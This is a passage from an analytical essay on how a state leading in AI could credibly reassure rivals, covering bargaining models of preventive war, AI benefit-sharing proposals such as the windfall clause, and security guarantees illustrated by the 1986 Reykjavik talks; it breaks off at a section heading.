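Let T be 10, Π 3, R 8 and C 1. If blocking the technology raises the monopolist's chance of staying in power from 0.5 to 0.9, the left side is 4 + 3 − 4 = 3, so the monopolist blocks it. If the chance is 0.9 whether or not it blocks, the left side is 3 − 7.2 = −4.2, so the monopolist lets the technology in. It loses its monopoly but grows richer from the taxes.

Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain the spread of railways. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 km of track and Germany 5,856 km, but the Habsburg empire had 1,357 km and Russia only 501 km. Landowners stood to lose income from industrialisation in all four places. In Britain and Germany they expected to keep their political power and did not resist. In Russia and the Habsburg empire the ruling elites saw industry as a threat to their rule and obstructed it. Acemoglu and Robinson admit that their explanation for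 the difference is speculative, and four countries are too few to settle the matter. In a later paper, *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2002), they find that elites are unlikely to block development if they are very secure or face strong political competition. Elites block it when they face little competition but their power is under threat.

This suggests that a rival's reaction to another state's lead in AI depends less on how much wealth it would lose than on whether it could still defend its share. A state that expects its nuclear weapons to protect it whoever leads may, like the British landowners, be content with a share of the proceeds. If it expects to lose that protection, it is more like the Russian nobility, and offering it a larger share does little to reassure it.

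*The Political Coase Theorem*, a laboratory experiment, supports the general idea. Participants reached better outcomes for the group when they had more ways to commit, even when only some of them could do so and when committing required them to redistribute power. But the stakes in a laboratory are tiny, and no participant can permanently eliminate another.

### If the advantage comes slowly or stays partial

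The rival fights in the earlier example because the leader's chance of winning jumps from 0.5 to 0.95 in one year. Suppose the rise takes three years instead, with the chance going to 0.65, then 0.8, then 0.95. The leader can give up the whole pie in each of the three years before its advantage is complete, which is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. It can leave the rival 2.4 from then on, and adding this amount, discounted by three years, brings the best credible promise to 4.46. That is more than the 4 the rival can get by fighting, so the deal holds even though the final balance of power is the same. If the rise took two years, the promise would be worth 3.84, slightly too little to prevent a fight.

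A smaller advantage also helps. If fighting destroys 20% of what is at stake and there is no growth, the rival prefers to fight only when the leader's chance of winning would rise above about 0.83 in a single year.

Some observers expect the change to be gradual. Another of Delaney's readers thinks that even superintelligence will look mostly like a harmless commercial product, and that its military uses will be fairly invisible at first. He compares its arrival to the spread of computers in armed forces rather than to the arrival of nuclear weapons. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon also expects delays between an AI system's idea for a weapon and an army's use of it, because people must still build the factories, organise production and train the forces. These delays would give a leader time to make payments while its rival could still punish a default.

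Rendall and colleagues take seriously that superintelligence could arrive very quickly. They point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so states may disagree about how far the balance has moved. A rival that can't tell whether the power shift is three years or six months away has to allow for the shorter time.

Sarah Kreps, in the same collection as Fearon, argues that a faster and more open race could be safer. She thinks the main danger is a long period in which states misjudge each other's capabilities, and a faster race would shorten that period. Her argument and Fearon's model address different causes of war. Speed could reduce the risk of misjudgement, but a sudden shift in power breaks the deal even between states that judge each other perfectly. If both are right, states would do best with good information about each other and a slow change in the balance of power.

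The lead might also be temporary. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think spies would soon erase any advantage, and Patell and Guest note that rivals would then need the leader's promises to hold only until they caught up. This helps if the leader can't do much with its lead in the meantime. In Powell's calculation, a temporary lead would make no difference, because the leader could use one year of superiority to fight and then keep the prize for good.

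### If coercion stays costly

Even a leader certain to win would keep its promise if it had more to lose than to gain by breaking it. Suppose the leader can take the rival's share by force, but doing so destroys some of the prize. Without growth, force would have to destroy a third of the prize for the leader's promise to be worth 4 to the rival. With the fivefold growth, a fifteenth would be enough, provided the rival's alternative was an attack that only prevented the growth. The larger prize gives the leader more to lose, so the prospect of destroying even a fairly small fraction of it can protect the rival's share.

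Fearon's chapter gives reasons to expect that coercion will stay risky. He compares conflicts between powers without nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the bigger, stronger side wins, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, which a weaker side can win if it is willing to run the greater risk. He also doubts that AI could make a leader confident of destroying a rival's nuclear forces in a surprise attack, because thousands of steps would have to go right and nobody could rehearse the whole operation under real conditions. If he is right, the leader can't take everything without risk, and the extreme case in which the promise falls to 1 doesn't arise.

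But nuclear weapons make the leader's promises to leave its rivals alone much more credible than its promises to pay them. Seizing a province would risk a nuclear response, but to stop paying a share of its AI income, the leader only has to keep its own money. The rival must then decide whether to threaten nuclear war over the missed payments, and in Fearon's auction it would probably care too little about the money for that threat to be believable.

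### Goodwill, reputation and domestic law

The models assume that a state takes whatever it can get, but real governments don't always do so. A leader might keep its word because its people value honesty or don't want to dominate anyone. It can make sense for the rival to accept a promise without being sure the leader will keep it. Suppose the leader could take everything without any loss to itself but has promised the rival half of the enlarged pie, worth 25 from next year. If the rival's alternative is an attack that only prevents the growth, it should accept if it thinks the chance that the leader will keep the promise is above 13%. Without growth, the chance would have to be above 67%.

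Patell and Guest explain why the leader can't show its goodwill simply by spending money on reassurance. An aggressive state gains even more than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive attack, because it can exploit its power later. It is therefore willing to pay just as much to look peaceful. The rival learns little from the spending unless the leader will also lose something if it breaks its word.

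The leader's intentions may also change, which Patell and Guest call the type shift problem. New officials replace old ones, and those who stay may want different things once they have enormous power. No government has ever had a decisive strategic advantage, so even an excellent record is weak evidence of how one would behave with it. In Fearon's model motives never change, so type shift is a reason for distrust in addition to the one he identified.

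Reputation is best at holding states to their promises when they expect to need each other again. A leader that cheats one rival may find that others refuse to trade or cooperate with it. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Threatening to stop cooperating after a betrayal doesn't help, because the victim will be dead. The threat is equally useless to a rival that the leader can permanently disarm. Patell and Guest think that a dominant state might outgrow its need for other countries' trust, and that its voters might not punish it for cheating a foreign adversary, particularly if they gained from it. They accept that a country may care whether it rules as a tyrant or prospers as an admired partner, but doubt that this would be enough by itself to make it keep its promises.

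Patell and Guest observe that sums that seem large today could look trivial after rapid growth, which weakens financial penalties for breaking a promise. The same growth also makes the promise cheaper to keep. A leader whose economy has grown fivefold could pay its rivals a tenth of its old income by giving up only 2% of its new income. Mild goodwill or a modest concern for its reputation might then be enough to keep the payments going. But neither motive would do much to restrain a leader that saw its rivals as a lasting danger and wanted to disarm them.

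Domestic law could help if the leader's legislature wrote the payments into statute and its courts enforced them. A government would then need a legislative majority to stop paying, and firms or regions that profited from the deal might oppose the change. Acemoglu and Robinson describe something similar in Britain, where the House of Lords protected landowners' interests for decades after electoral reform had begun to weaken them. But the landowners sat in the Lords themselves, and a foreign rival would have no seat in the leader's legislature. The leader's institutions also might not survive the arrival of powerful AI. Fearon's chapter cites work by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar on how a head of state or the head of an AI project could seize power using a workforce of AI systems loyal to one person. That person could then ignore both the domestic courts and the foreign rivals who were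 owed payments.

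## Guaranteed shares of AI wealth

A leader that expects AI to make it much richer could offer its rivals part of the new wealth. It would give away income it would never have had without AI, and it would keep its territory and armed forces. But most of the money would arrive only after the leader had gained supremacy, when its rivals could no longer make it pay. The form of the payment partly determines how serious that problem is.

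### Forms a share could take

| Form | Who pays | When | How easily the leader could take it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| A percentage of AI profits or national output | AI companies, or the government out of taxes | Every year, once the wealth arrives | Very easily, by not paying |
| Shares in AI companies | The company that issues the shares, or a government that buys them | Ownership passes at once and dividends follow | By freezing or seizing the shares |
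| An international fund | Companies and governments | As the fund pays out | Easily for future contributions, less easily for money the fund already holds |
| Cash in advance | The leader's taxpayers or lenders | Before the leader gains supremacy | Hardly at all without force |
| Access to AI services | AI companies, perhaps with a subsidy | Continuously | Within minutes, by closing accounts |
| Claims on resources in space | Nobody at first | Perhaps decades later | Easily, if the leader controls the way there |

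Unlike a fixed sum, a percentage grows with the leader's economy. But if the percentage is of profits, the rival would have to check the leader's accounts, and companies are good at moving profits to wherever they owe the least. A share of national output would be harder to manipulate, though the leader would then also pay for growth unrelated to AI.

Company shares would give the rival a reason to want the leader's programme to succeed, since sabotage would reduce the value of the rival's own shares. Share prices also reflect expected profits, so a rival that doubted the leader's word could sell to a neutral investor immediately instead of waiting for dividends. The leader could still freeze the shares of a rival that kept them, as Western governments froze Russian central bank reserves in 2022.

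Cash in advance is the only form of payment that does not require the rival to trust the leader's later conduct. But the leader must then trust the rival, which could keep the money and go on racing, or spend it on weapons. The leader would also have to pay out of its present wealth, or borrow against future wealth that may never come.

Access to AI services would be a real concession to some rivals. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were all unavailable in China in January 2025, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a Centre for the Governance of AI report by Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025). They warn that a foreign supplier could coerce a country that comes to rely on its AI for growth and public services. Technology from a rival also arouses suspicion. US rules from January 2026 require certain chips sold to China to pass through the United States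 for testing, and Fudan University reports that this has increased Chinese fears of tampering and hidden backdoors.

Space resources are the most speculative item. Justen (2024), in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, suggests that if AI progress is very fast, a leader could offer solar power collected in space, or helium-3 from the Moon as fuel for nuclear fusion. A leader gives up almost nothing today by promising a share of these resources, so a rival would probably place little value on the promise.

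### From donated profits to strategic payments

The best-known early proposal concerned companies rather than states. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, suggested that AI companies should promise to donate part of any extremely large profits for the benefit of humanity, and that they should do so before any of them had a serious prospect of earning such profits. The rate would rise with the company's profits as a share of the whole world's output:

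| Profits as a share of world output | Donation from profits within that band |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In one example, a company makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when the world's output is $268 trillion. It owes 1% of the $2.412 trillion in the second band and 20% of the $2.32 trillion in the third, for a total of about $488 billion, or almost 10% of its profits.

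The clause was meant mainly to help people who lose their jobs to AI and to reduce inequality, so a rival government could not count on receiving anything from it. But O'Keefe and colleagues noted that spreading the money across borders might reduce hostile competition for the benefits of AI.

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) applies the idea to foreign policy. It is modelled on Atoms for Peace, a US programme that President Eisenhower announced in 1953 to promote peaceful uses of nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. O'Keefe proposes that the United States and its democratic allies regulate their own AI for safety and keep the most dangerous systems from spreading to outsiders. Members would also share the benefits of AI, partly to compensate them for the burden of regulation. This could help a leader keep its allies and suppliers together, but it offers little to a rival that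 stays outside.

Justen's proposal comes closer to paying rivals for a lead. He wants the United States to use shared benefits both to draw other states into agreements on safe AI and to secure its own lead, which would give it time to slow down and work on safety. The United States might give competitors AI systems that are useful mainly for defence, in return for credible promises to stop certain dangerous projects and not to steal its models. It might offer Taiwan and other key suppliers money and protection in return for chips and stronger export controls.

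Justen distinguishes benefit sharing from power sharing. Benefit sharing, such as aid payments or monitored access to a model, gives others gains from AI without changing the balance of power much. Power sharing changes that balance by giving others advanced models to run themselves, offensive weapons, or a veto over how the leader uses its AI. He thinks a state asked to give up its own advanced AI programme may need a share of power, because it could not be sure the benefits would keep coming.

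He admits that the line is blurred, since a very large payment that the leader can't withdraw also makes the recipient stronger. Payments that the rival can rely on tend to erode the lead. The leader could preserve its lead by making payments that it can stop at any time, but these would give the rival little security. Monitored access to AI involves the same trade-off. The leader could offer models one to three generations old, slow them down, or limit them to fields such as medicine, but each precaution makes the offer worth less.

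Dennis and colleagues cover a wider range of motives, including growth in poorer countries and those countries' wish to control their own technology. Their main point about a race between great powers is that a share of the benefits makes losing less bad. A rival that believes the promise may do better by cutting its AI spending and taking its share than by entering a risky race. They also suggest that an extremely dominant United States could offer limited, conditional benefits to reassure its competitors, though they expect this to be politically difficult.

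Their report also explains why money may be safer to share than chips or algorithms. They cite research suggesting that sharing technology can narrow the gap between a leader and a laggard, and so tempt the laggard into a race it would otherwise have avoided. One of their financial options is a global fund that would buy shares in companies along the AI supply chain and pay out the dividends internationally. The fund would earn more when AI disrupted the economy more, which is when people would most need the money.

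Such schemes have a discouraging record. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, point out that poorer countries supply genetic material for medical research but usually do not get the resulting products in return. They expect AI benefit sharing to reinforce the power of the United States and China unless other countries find ways to bargain for more. A great-power rival has more to bargain with than poorer countries do, at least until the leader gains supremacy.

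### Why a small share might be enough

The main argument for paying rivals in AI wealth is that a leader could become rich enough to make other countries rich for a small share of its wealth. Giving everyone in the world $40,000 a year would have cost about $300 trillion in 2017, nearly four times the world's output. If the world economy grew 75-fold, the same payments would take only 5% of output.

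Extra wealth also matters less to people who already have a lot of it, which should make a rival more willing to accept a certain share than to gamble on winning everything. Suppose that the leader's economy is worth 30 and the rival's 20. Whoever wins the race will have an economy of 300, and the rival has a 40% chance of winning. If it loses, it stays at 20. (These figures, like those in the later examples, are invented.)

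A rival that valued every unit of income equally would expect 0.4 × 300 + 0.6 × 20 = 132 from racing, so it would want a payment of 112 to stop. But if each doubling of its income were worth the same to it, the gamble would be worth no more than a certain income of 20 × 15^0.4, or about 59. It would accept any payment over 39. The effect is stronger when the prize is larger:

| | Winner's economy reaches 300 | Winner's economy reaches 3,000 |
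|---|---|---|
| Payment needed if every unit counts equally | 112 (37% of the winner's economy) | 1,192 (40%) |
| Payment needed if every doubling counts equally | 39 (13%) | 128 (4%) |

States also have a reason to agree early, while neither knows who will win, because a sharing agreement then works as insurance. Suppose two states each have an income of 20 and an equal chance of winning, which would raise the winner's income to 300 and leave the loser's at 20. If they value every doubling of income equally, each would consider this gamble as good as a guaranteed income of about 77. If the winner has to pay the loser 100, that figure rises to about 155, twice as much.

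If all this is right, making sure that the share isn't zero matters more than settling whether it will be 5% or 10%.

### When a rival cares about its relative position

The payment of 128 would leave the rival more than seven times richer but much weaker compared with the leader, because its economy would fall from two-thirds the size of the leader's to about one-twentieth. In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that states turn down profitable cooperation when their partners would gain more, because a partner may later become an enemy.

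He expressed this as U = V − k(W − V), where V is what a state gains, W is what its partner gains, and k measures how much the state minds the gap. Suppose the leader offers a share of new AI wealth, and the rival could prevent this wealth from arising if there were no deal. The rival should then accept only a share greater than k/(1 + 2k). That is about 8% if k is 0.1, 25% if k is 0.5, and 33% if k is 1. As k rises further, the share approaches one half. This minimum share doesn't depend on the total amount of wealth, so abundance doesn't make a rival of this kind easier to satisfy.

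Robert Powell identified a limit to this objection in 1991. In his model, states care only about their own wealth, but they will still refuse an unequal deal if the partner could use its larger gain to attack them. When war is so expensive that nobody would use force, they can cooperate. The same year, Duncan Snidal showed that relative gains matter most between two states and quickly matter less as the number of states grows. In a larger group, a state that refuses a deal may fall behind all the others that accept similar ones.

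Snidal's argument applies only to a limited extent here because the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else in AI. Powell's is more useful because it explains why a rival might tolerate the gap as long as its nuclear weapons protect it, but not if it expects AI to remove that protection.

### What a transfer does to a race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, offer a simple model of the decision to race. Two countries each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate and take less care. Exactly one of them gets there first. The rest of the model consists of four numbers:

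- A is the value of coming first.
- B is the value of coming second, since the second country can still adopt the technology.
- x is the chance that a country at the normal pace beats one that accelerates. It is below 0.5. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance.
- c is the cost of the extra danger. Both countries bear it if either accelerates.

A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. This gains it (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average, at a cost of c. If the gain exceeds c, accelerating is better whatever the other country does, although both would be better off if neither accelerated. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. If c is larger, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and each country will hold back only if it expects the other to.

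Their model has no side payments. As an extension, suppose that the winner must pay the loser an amount s. The winner then gets A − s and the loser B + s, so the gap between them shrinks by 2s, and racing dominates only while

(0.5 − x)(A − B − 2s) > c

Let A be 100, B 20, x 0.3 and c 10. Without a transfer, the left side is 0.2 × 80 = 16, so both countries race. The two sides are equal when s is 15, and above that, restraint can hold. The average payoffs to one country are:

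| | No transfer | Transfer of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 | 60 |
| It races, the other holds back | 66 | 58 |
| It holds back, the other races | 34 | 42 |
| Both race | 50 | 50 |

With the transfer, a country that expects the other to hold back will hold back too, because it gets 60 instead of the 58 it would get by racing. If it expects the other to race, it will still race, because it gets 50 instead of the 42 it would get by holding back. The payment therefore makes an agreement possible, but the countries still have to reach one, and each must be able to check that the other is keeping it.

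They also have to believe that the winner will pay. If they think there is a 50% chance that it will, the promised transfer has to exceed 30 to have the same effect. If they think the chance is below 37.5%, even a promise to split everything equally would not be enough.

A leader could avoid much of this problem by paying its rival every year. Abraham and colleagues also model countries that invest every year until AGI arrives and earn some income from their AI in the meantime. Suppose a rival would earn the same income whether it raced or held back, and the leader pays it a yearly sum to hold back. With the figures above and no transfer at the end, the sum has to exceed 6 × (1 − p)/p, where p is the chance that AGI does not arrive that year. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, 0.67 a year is enough. The required payment rises to 6 if the chance is 50%, and to 54 if it is 90%.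 Small annual payments could therefore hold off a race while AGI seems distant, but the leader would have to pay far more just before it arrives.

In the RAND model, more danger makes racing less attractive. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this stops being true once a race is under way. Each side then assumes that if it doesn't deploy its AGI, the other will. A catastrophe would hurt both equally, whoever caused it, so the danger cancels out when a side compares going first with going second, and its choice depends only on the prize.

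Tan works out what share of the prize the second side must get before the first will wait as long as would be best for both together:

S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

π is the chance that the AGI is safe, D is the damage to each side if it isn't, and I is the cost of deploying it. With π at 0.8 and I at 10, the share is 14% if D is 10, 40% if D is 100, and 49% if D is 1,000. The share never exceeds one half, because neither side gains from being first when the split is equal.

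Tan's result depends heavily on the assumption that waiting does not reduce the danger from the other side. If one country's restraint makes the other more careful, that danger again affects the decision to wait, and a smaller share is enough. The two models also address slightly different problems. A transfer in the RAND model only has to make restraint possible, while Tan's share has to produce the best timing for both sides.

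*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds "enmity", or how much a firm minds losing to another, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as it would mind a disaster). In the model, firms compete to build a transformative AI, and each can go faster by taking less care. When enmity is 0.8 and the leading firm's ability exceeds the next firm's by 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level that gives a 25% chance of avoiding disaster (0.2/0.8). If every firm pledges half of its winnings to causes that all of them like fairly well (0.2 on the same scale), that chance rises to 45%. To raise it to 100%, they would have to pledge about 79% of their winnings.

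These models differ, but none of them suggests that a token share will stop a race between bitter rivals. The 4% in the earlier example was enough only because the rival cared about its own comfort and not about who won. Bova and colleagues offer some evidence that firms would sign an agreement. They found that firms gain from joining in a wide range of cases, more often when the competition is more dangerous, and that learning how strong the others are rarely makes firms want to leave. But their findings cover only the period before anyone has won, and they accept that a winner might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts and refuse to pay.

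### Could payments encourage more racing?

If states can earn money by giving up a race, they have a reason to enter one. Justen warns that if states expect the United States to pay them for slowing down, they may speed up their programmes to improve their bargaining position. In the earlier bargaining example, raising the rival's chance of winning a fight from 20% to 40% raised the least it would accept from 5 to 25. The rival could therefore spend anything less than 20 on improving its chances and still gain. Much of the leader's payment would then cover the cost of building up the threat it was meant to remove.

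The leader can reduce this temptation by setting the terms early, before other states have time to build up their arms. It could also tie each state's share to something an arms build-up doesn't change, such as population, although the leader's strongest rivals might then ask for more.

Paying only states that hold back helps even more. In the extended RAND model, suppose that the winner owes nothing to a loser that raced. A country that races alone then expects 66 − 0.7s, because it has a 70% chance of winning and having to pay, and gets no transfer if it loses. Restraint becomes stable once s exceeds about 8.6, down from 15. If s exceeds about 22.9, holding back is better even when the other country races, so neither has to trust the other to hold back. If the transfer went to any loser, s would have to reach 40, an equal split, to achieve this. The condition works only if the countries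 can tell who raced, which is hard when much of the work is software and secret experiments.

### Companies own most of the wealth

In the United States, private companies will earn most of the AI profits, so the government would have to collect a share of them before it could give any to China. Taxes are the obvious means, but at the present federal corporate tax rate of 21%, giving China 10% of AI profits would use almost half of the revenue from taxing them.

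The companies could make the promise themselves. O'Keefe and colleagues think that American law would allow a windfall clause, because courts give managers wide freedom over donations and judge a decision by its expected cost at the time. For a company with a 1% chance of the $5 trillion profit, they put the present cost of signing at about $649 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. If the chance were 50%, the cost would be over $32 billion, and shareholders would have much more reason to object. Companies can therefore make such promises most easily while a windfall still seems unlikely.

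Even an early promise may not last. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns, and anything above the cap was to go to a non-profit organisation. By early 2025, according to reports cited by Dennis and colleagues, it was planning to drop this arrangement to attract more investment. At the time, it faced no threat from a foreign power and had not yet made the enormous profits that the cap was meant for.

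A government could instead take a direct stake in the industry. The US export rules of January 2026 already require exporters to hand over part of the revenue from certain chip sales to China, as Fudan University notes. The Asset's *China US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different* describes growing American support for a public fund that would give citizens a share of AI wealth. Its backers range from Donald Trump to the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, and OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed similar ideas. The article also warns that a government that owns part of an AI company may hesitate to restrain it.

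Such a fund would give the government AI wealth of its own to share, but the citizens who were promised the money would probably object to sending some of it to a rival. Voters in rich countries have not supported much aid even to poor countries. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. If the country leading in AI wanted to pay its main competitor several times that share, it would have to persuade its public that the alternative was worse, and keep their support after the danger had passed.

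## Security guarantees and promises of restraint

A government that expects the leader to overthrow it has little use for a share of the leader's profits. The leader could address that fear directly with a security guarantee, and would give up almost nothing by offering one if it never meant to attack.

### Four kinds of guarantee

The simplest guarantee is a promise not to attack or coerce. China has promised since 1964 never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, and an AI leader might similarly promise never to use its systems to invade a rival, disable its forces or bring down its government. Coercion is harder to define than attack. If the leader cut off AI services during a trade dispute, the two sides could disagree about whether this was blackmail or an ordinary business decision.

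A promise to defend commits the leader to help if somebody else attacks, as the United States has promised Japan and South Korea. This might persuade a small state with a dangerous neighbour to give up its own AI programme. It would mean little to China, which would mainly fear the leader itself.

A limit on the leader's capabilities restricts what it can build, whatever its intentions. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up nearly all defences against each other's long-range missiles, so that each remained vulnerable to retaliation. Each side could use satellites to photograph the other's radars and launchers. An AI leader might agree not to develop systems for tracking submarines, but rivals could not use satellites to check its software.

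The leader could also transfer defensive technology, such as software that finds and repairs weaknesses in the rival's computer networks. Once the rival can run the technology alone, it no longer has to rely on the leader's promises. But few technologies are purely defensive. The same software would also find weaknesses in the leader's networks, and a missile shield makes it safer for its owner to fire first.

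### When the guarantor is also the threat

Most defense guarantees involve three parties. South Korea has to judge whether the United States would fight North Korea on its behalf, but it doesn't have to fear an American invasion. A state facing a rival's AI supremacy would be seeking a guarantee from the country that threatens it.

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller warns that reputations change slowly and that foreign audiences can nearly always find something that confirms their suspicions. When a state's words and actions conflict, these audiences believe the actions. Racing hard for AGI therefore makes reassurance more difficult, though slowing down might not change many minds. Mueller says a leader can also reassure rivals by staying vulnerable to punishment, as long as the rivals believe they could hurt the leader enough. It might even deliberately leave its data centres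 exposed to sabotage. He thinks this would be hard for the United States, whose AI industry is large, has a lot of spare capacity and belongs mostly to private firms.

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would make this official doctrine, be open about its military posture, and avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest it wants to subjugate anyone. He accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, and sees the promises as a base for other measures. The exchange may become less equal over time. The rival's promise protects the leader while the leader is vulnerable, and the leader's promise protects the rival's data centres, but the rival will later worry more about its government.

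Frelinger and Mueller rely less on promises. They want the United States to prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces and to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, however the race turns out. Such preparations would help whichever state was behind, but if the leader made them, a rival might see them as a threat.

*AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), uses "restraint" to mean a foreign policy with fewer military commitments abroad and more investment at home. On this view, China's progress in AI matters only if it endangers the American homeland, which nuclear deterrence makes unlikely. Such a policy might reassure China more than any declaration, because China could see the forces leave. But it would also make American promises to defend allies less believable, and a new president could reverse the policy.

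### What a promise of restraint would need

In their February 2026 paper, Patell and Guest use "restraint" to mean that the United States decides, and promises its adversaries, not to threaten their survival, even if it acquires AI that would make this easy. They call threatening a country's survival "trampling" it. The promise is narrow, since the United States could still develop the AI, grow much richer than its rivals and put pressure on them over lesser matters. They argue that restraint would serve American interests and would not be a concession, because a war with a near-equal would be extremely damaging even if the United States won. At times during the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than victory.

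Since an aggressive state would pay as much as a peaceful one to look harmless, a believable promise needs something that makes trampling unattractive or impossible. In their model, the American government is either restrained or aggressive, and its adversary doesn't know which. The government accepts a penalty m, which it pays only if it breaks its promise. The adversary then either attacks, at a cost of c to each side, or waits while the United States gains a decisive advantage. An aggressive government would gain V from using that advantage, so it keeps its promise only if

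m ≥ V

If an aggressive government gains V = 50 by breaking its word, a penalty of 40 leaves it 10 better off, but a penalty of 50 is enough to stop it. The adversary still can't tell which type of government it faces, but it doesn't need to, because a penalty of that size restrains both types.

The model also gives the highest risk of a type shift that the adversary will accept. Let p be the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive and breaks its promise, c the adversary's loss from war, and L its loss if the United States tramples it. The adversary waits only if p is no greater than c/L. If it would lose 20 from war and 100 from being trampled, it can tolerate a 20% chance. If it would lose 400 from being trampled, it can tolerate only 5%. A penalty larger than anything even the most aggressive government could gain by breaking the promise would still work, whoever was in office,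 but it is difficult to find one that large and ensure that the United States would face it.

The measures the United States could take soon are much weaker than that. It could hold regular talks with its adversaries, appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, and write respect for sovereignty into the instructions that govern its AI models. Congress could demand more say over first strikes, though it would have to draft the law carefully. A 2014 bill on war powers defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is expected to last, more than a week, so it might not cover an AI-run strike that involved no soldiers and was over in an hour. The law on covert action has similar gaps, since a president can limit advance notice to eight members of Congress or, in some cases, delay notice. Patell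 and Guest also suggest ending the waivers that exempt some secret weapons programmes from normal reporting to Congress, at least for weapons derived from AI. They admit that such rules could alarm rivals, who might take them as a sign that these weapons were close. They expect no single measure to be enough, but think several together might be.

### Deposits, locks and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest also consider ways to make trampling impossible. The United States could build only AI systems that lack the necessary abilities, or that refuse to help with it no matter who asks. Developers can't yet make refusals reliable. An adversary would also have to check that the systems it knows about are harmless and that no secret ones exist. Even systems with these limits could speed up ordinary research that leads to new weapons, or help build successors without the limits.

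The United States could also deposit something valuable with a third party, which would keep it if the United States broke its promise. Money would work badly, because the United States would eventually want it back and could wait until then before attacking. Patell and Guest prefer AI chips. The United States could keep a large number of them in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely as long as it kept its promise. If it didn't, the host could seize or destroy them. A leader with overwhelming power might recover the chips by force, so the deposit would have to be worth more than the gain from cheating. If that gain is 50 and the leader has a 60% chance of getting the deposit back, the deposit must be worth at least 50/0.4 = 125.

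"Active shields" are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. They would reassure a rival only if they made up most of the leader's arsenal, the rival could inspect them, and neither side could fool them. A leader might fake an attack on itself to unlock them, and a rival might hide a real attack to keep them locked. A simpler lock that disables a missile when it enters the rival's airspace would be harder to fool, because it depends only on the missile's location.

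The leader could also accept a penalty that takes effect automatically, such as a switch that cuts power to its military data centres if it strikes first. Patell and Guest compare this to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to stop them. Britain, France and Germany triggered this provision in 2025, and the sanctions formally returned. But Russia and China refused to recognise them, so even an automatic penalty depended on other states to enforce it.

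Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits on its sovereignty today, and they don't claim it should. They leave open how other countries could make similar promises, and whether restraint is better than keeping a balance of AI capabilities. They also worry that rivals could use the same mechanisms to extract promises that go well beyond respect for the rivals' own sovereignty.

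### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

In 1983 President Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme for a shield against nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union feared that the United States could strike first and then use the shield to stop the remaining Soviet missiles. Reagan offered to share the technology when he met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Geneva in 1985, but Gorbachev did not find the offer credible, according to the Nuclear Museum.

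Reagan and Gorbachev met again in Reykjavik in October 1986. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks records that Gorbachev opened by asking both sides to keep to the ABM Treaty for ten years and to confine work on space-based defences to laboratories. That afternoon Reagan made a much more detailed offer, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. The two countries would eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles, and the United States would immediately sign a treaty committing it to share the benefits of its defences. Without ballistic missiles, he argued, neither side could combine a first strike with a shield. He also appealed to America's record, saying that when it alone had nuclear weapons after the war, it could have dictated to the whole world but had offered to put them under international control.

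Gorbachev replied that he couldn't take the idea of sharing seriously, because the United States would not give the Soviet Union oil-drilling equipment, automatic machinery or "even milk factories". He said it would take a second American revolution for the country to share its most advanced technology, and that this would not happen. Reagan said he would give up the project himself if he thought others would not get the benefits. Gorbachev answered that he didn't think the president knew what the project contained.

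Reagan may well have been sincere, but Gorbachev still had good reasons to doubt the offer. Reagan had little more than two years left in office, and no shield would be ready by then. His successors would have had to hand over the technology against the wishes of many American officials, which would have shown Soviet engineers how to defeat it. Gorbachev preferred a limit on testing, because it would have applied immediately and the Soviets could have checked compliance with at least part of it.

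The talks failed the next day over that restriction. The final American offer, recorded in the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting*, would have kept both sides in the ABM Treaty for ten years while letting them continue any research, development and testing that it allowed. Gorbachev insisted on confining the work to laboratories. Jack Matlock, one of Reagan's advisers, later argued that this limit would have made little difference to SDI, which was still at an early stage of research and never produced a working shield.

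An American offer to share defensive AI with China would meet the same objection while the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips. The United States would probably have to share something less valuable before China would believe an offer to share the most valuable technology.

### The Budapest Memorandum

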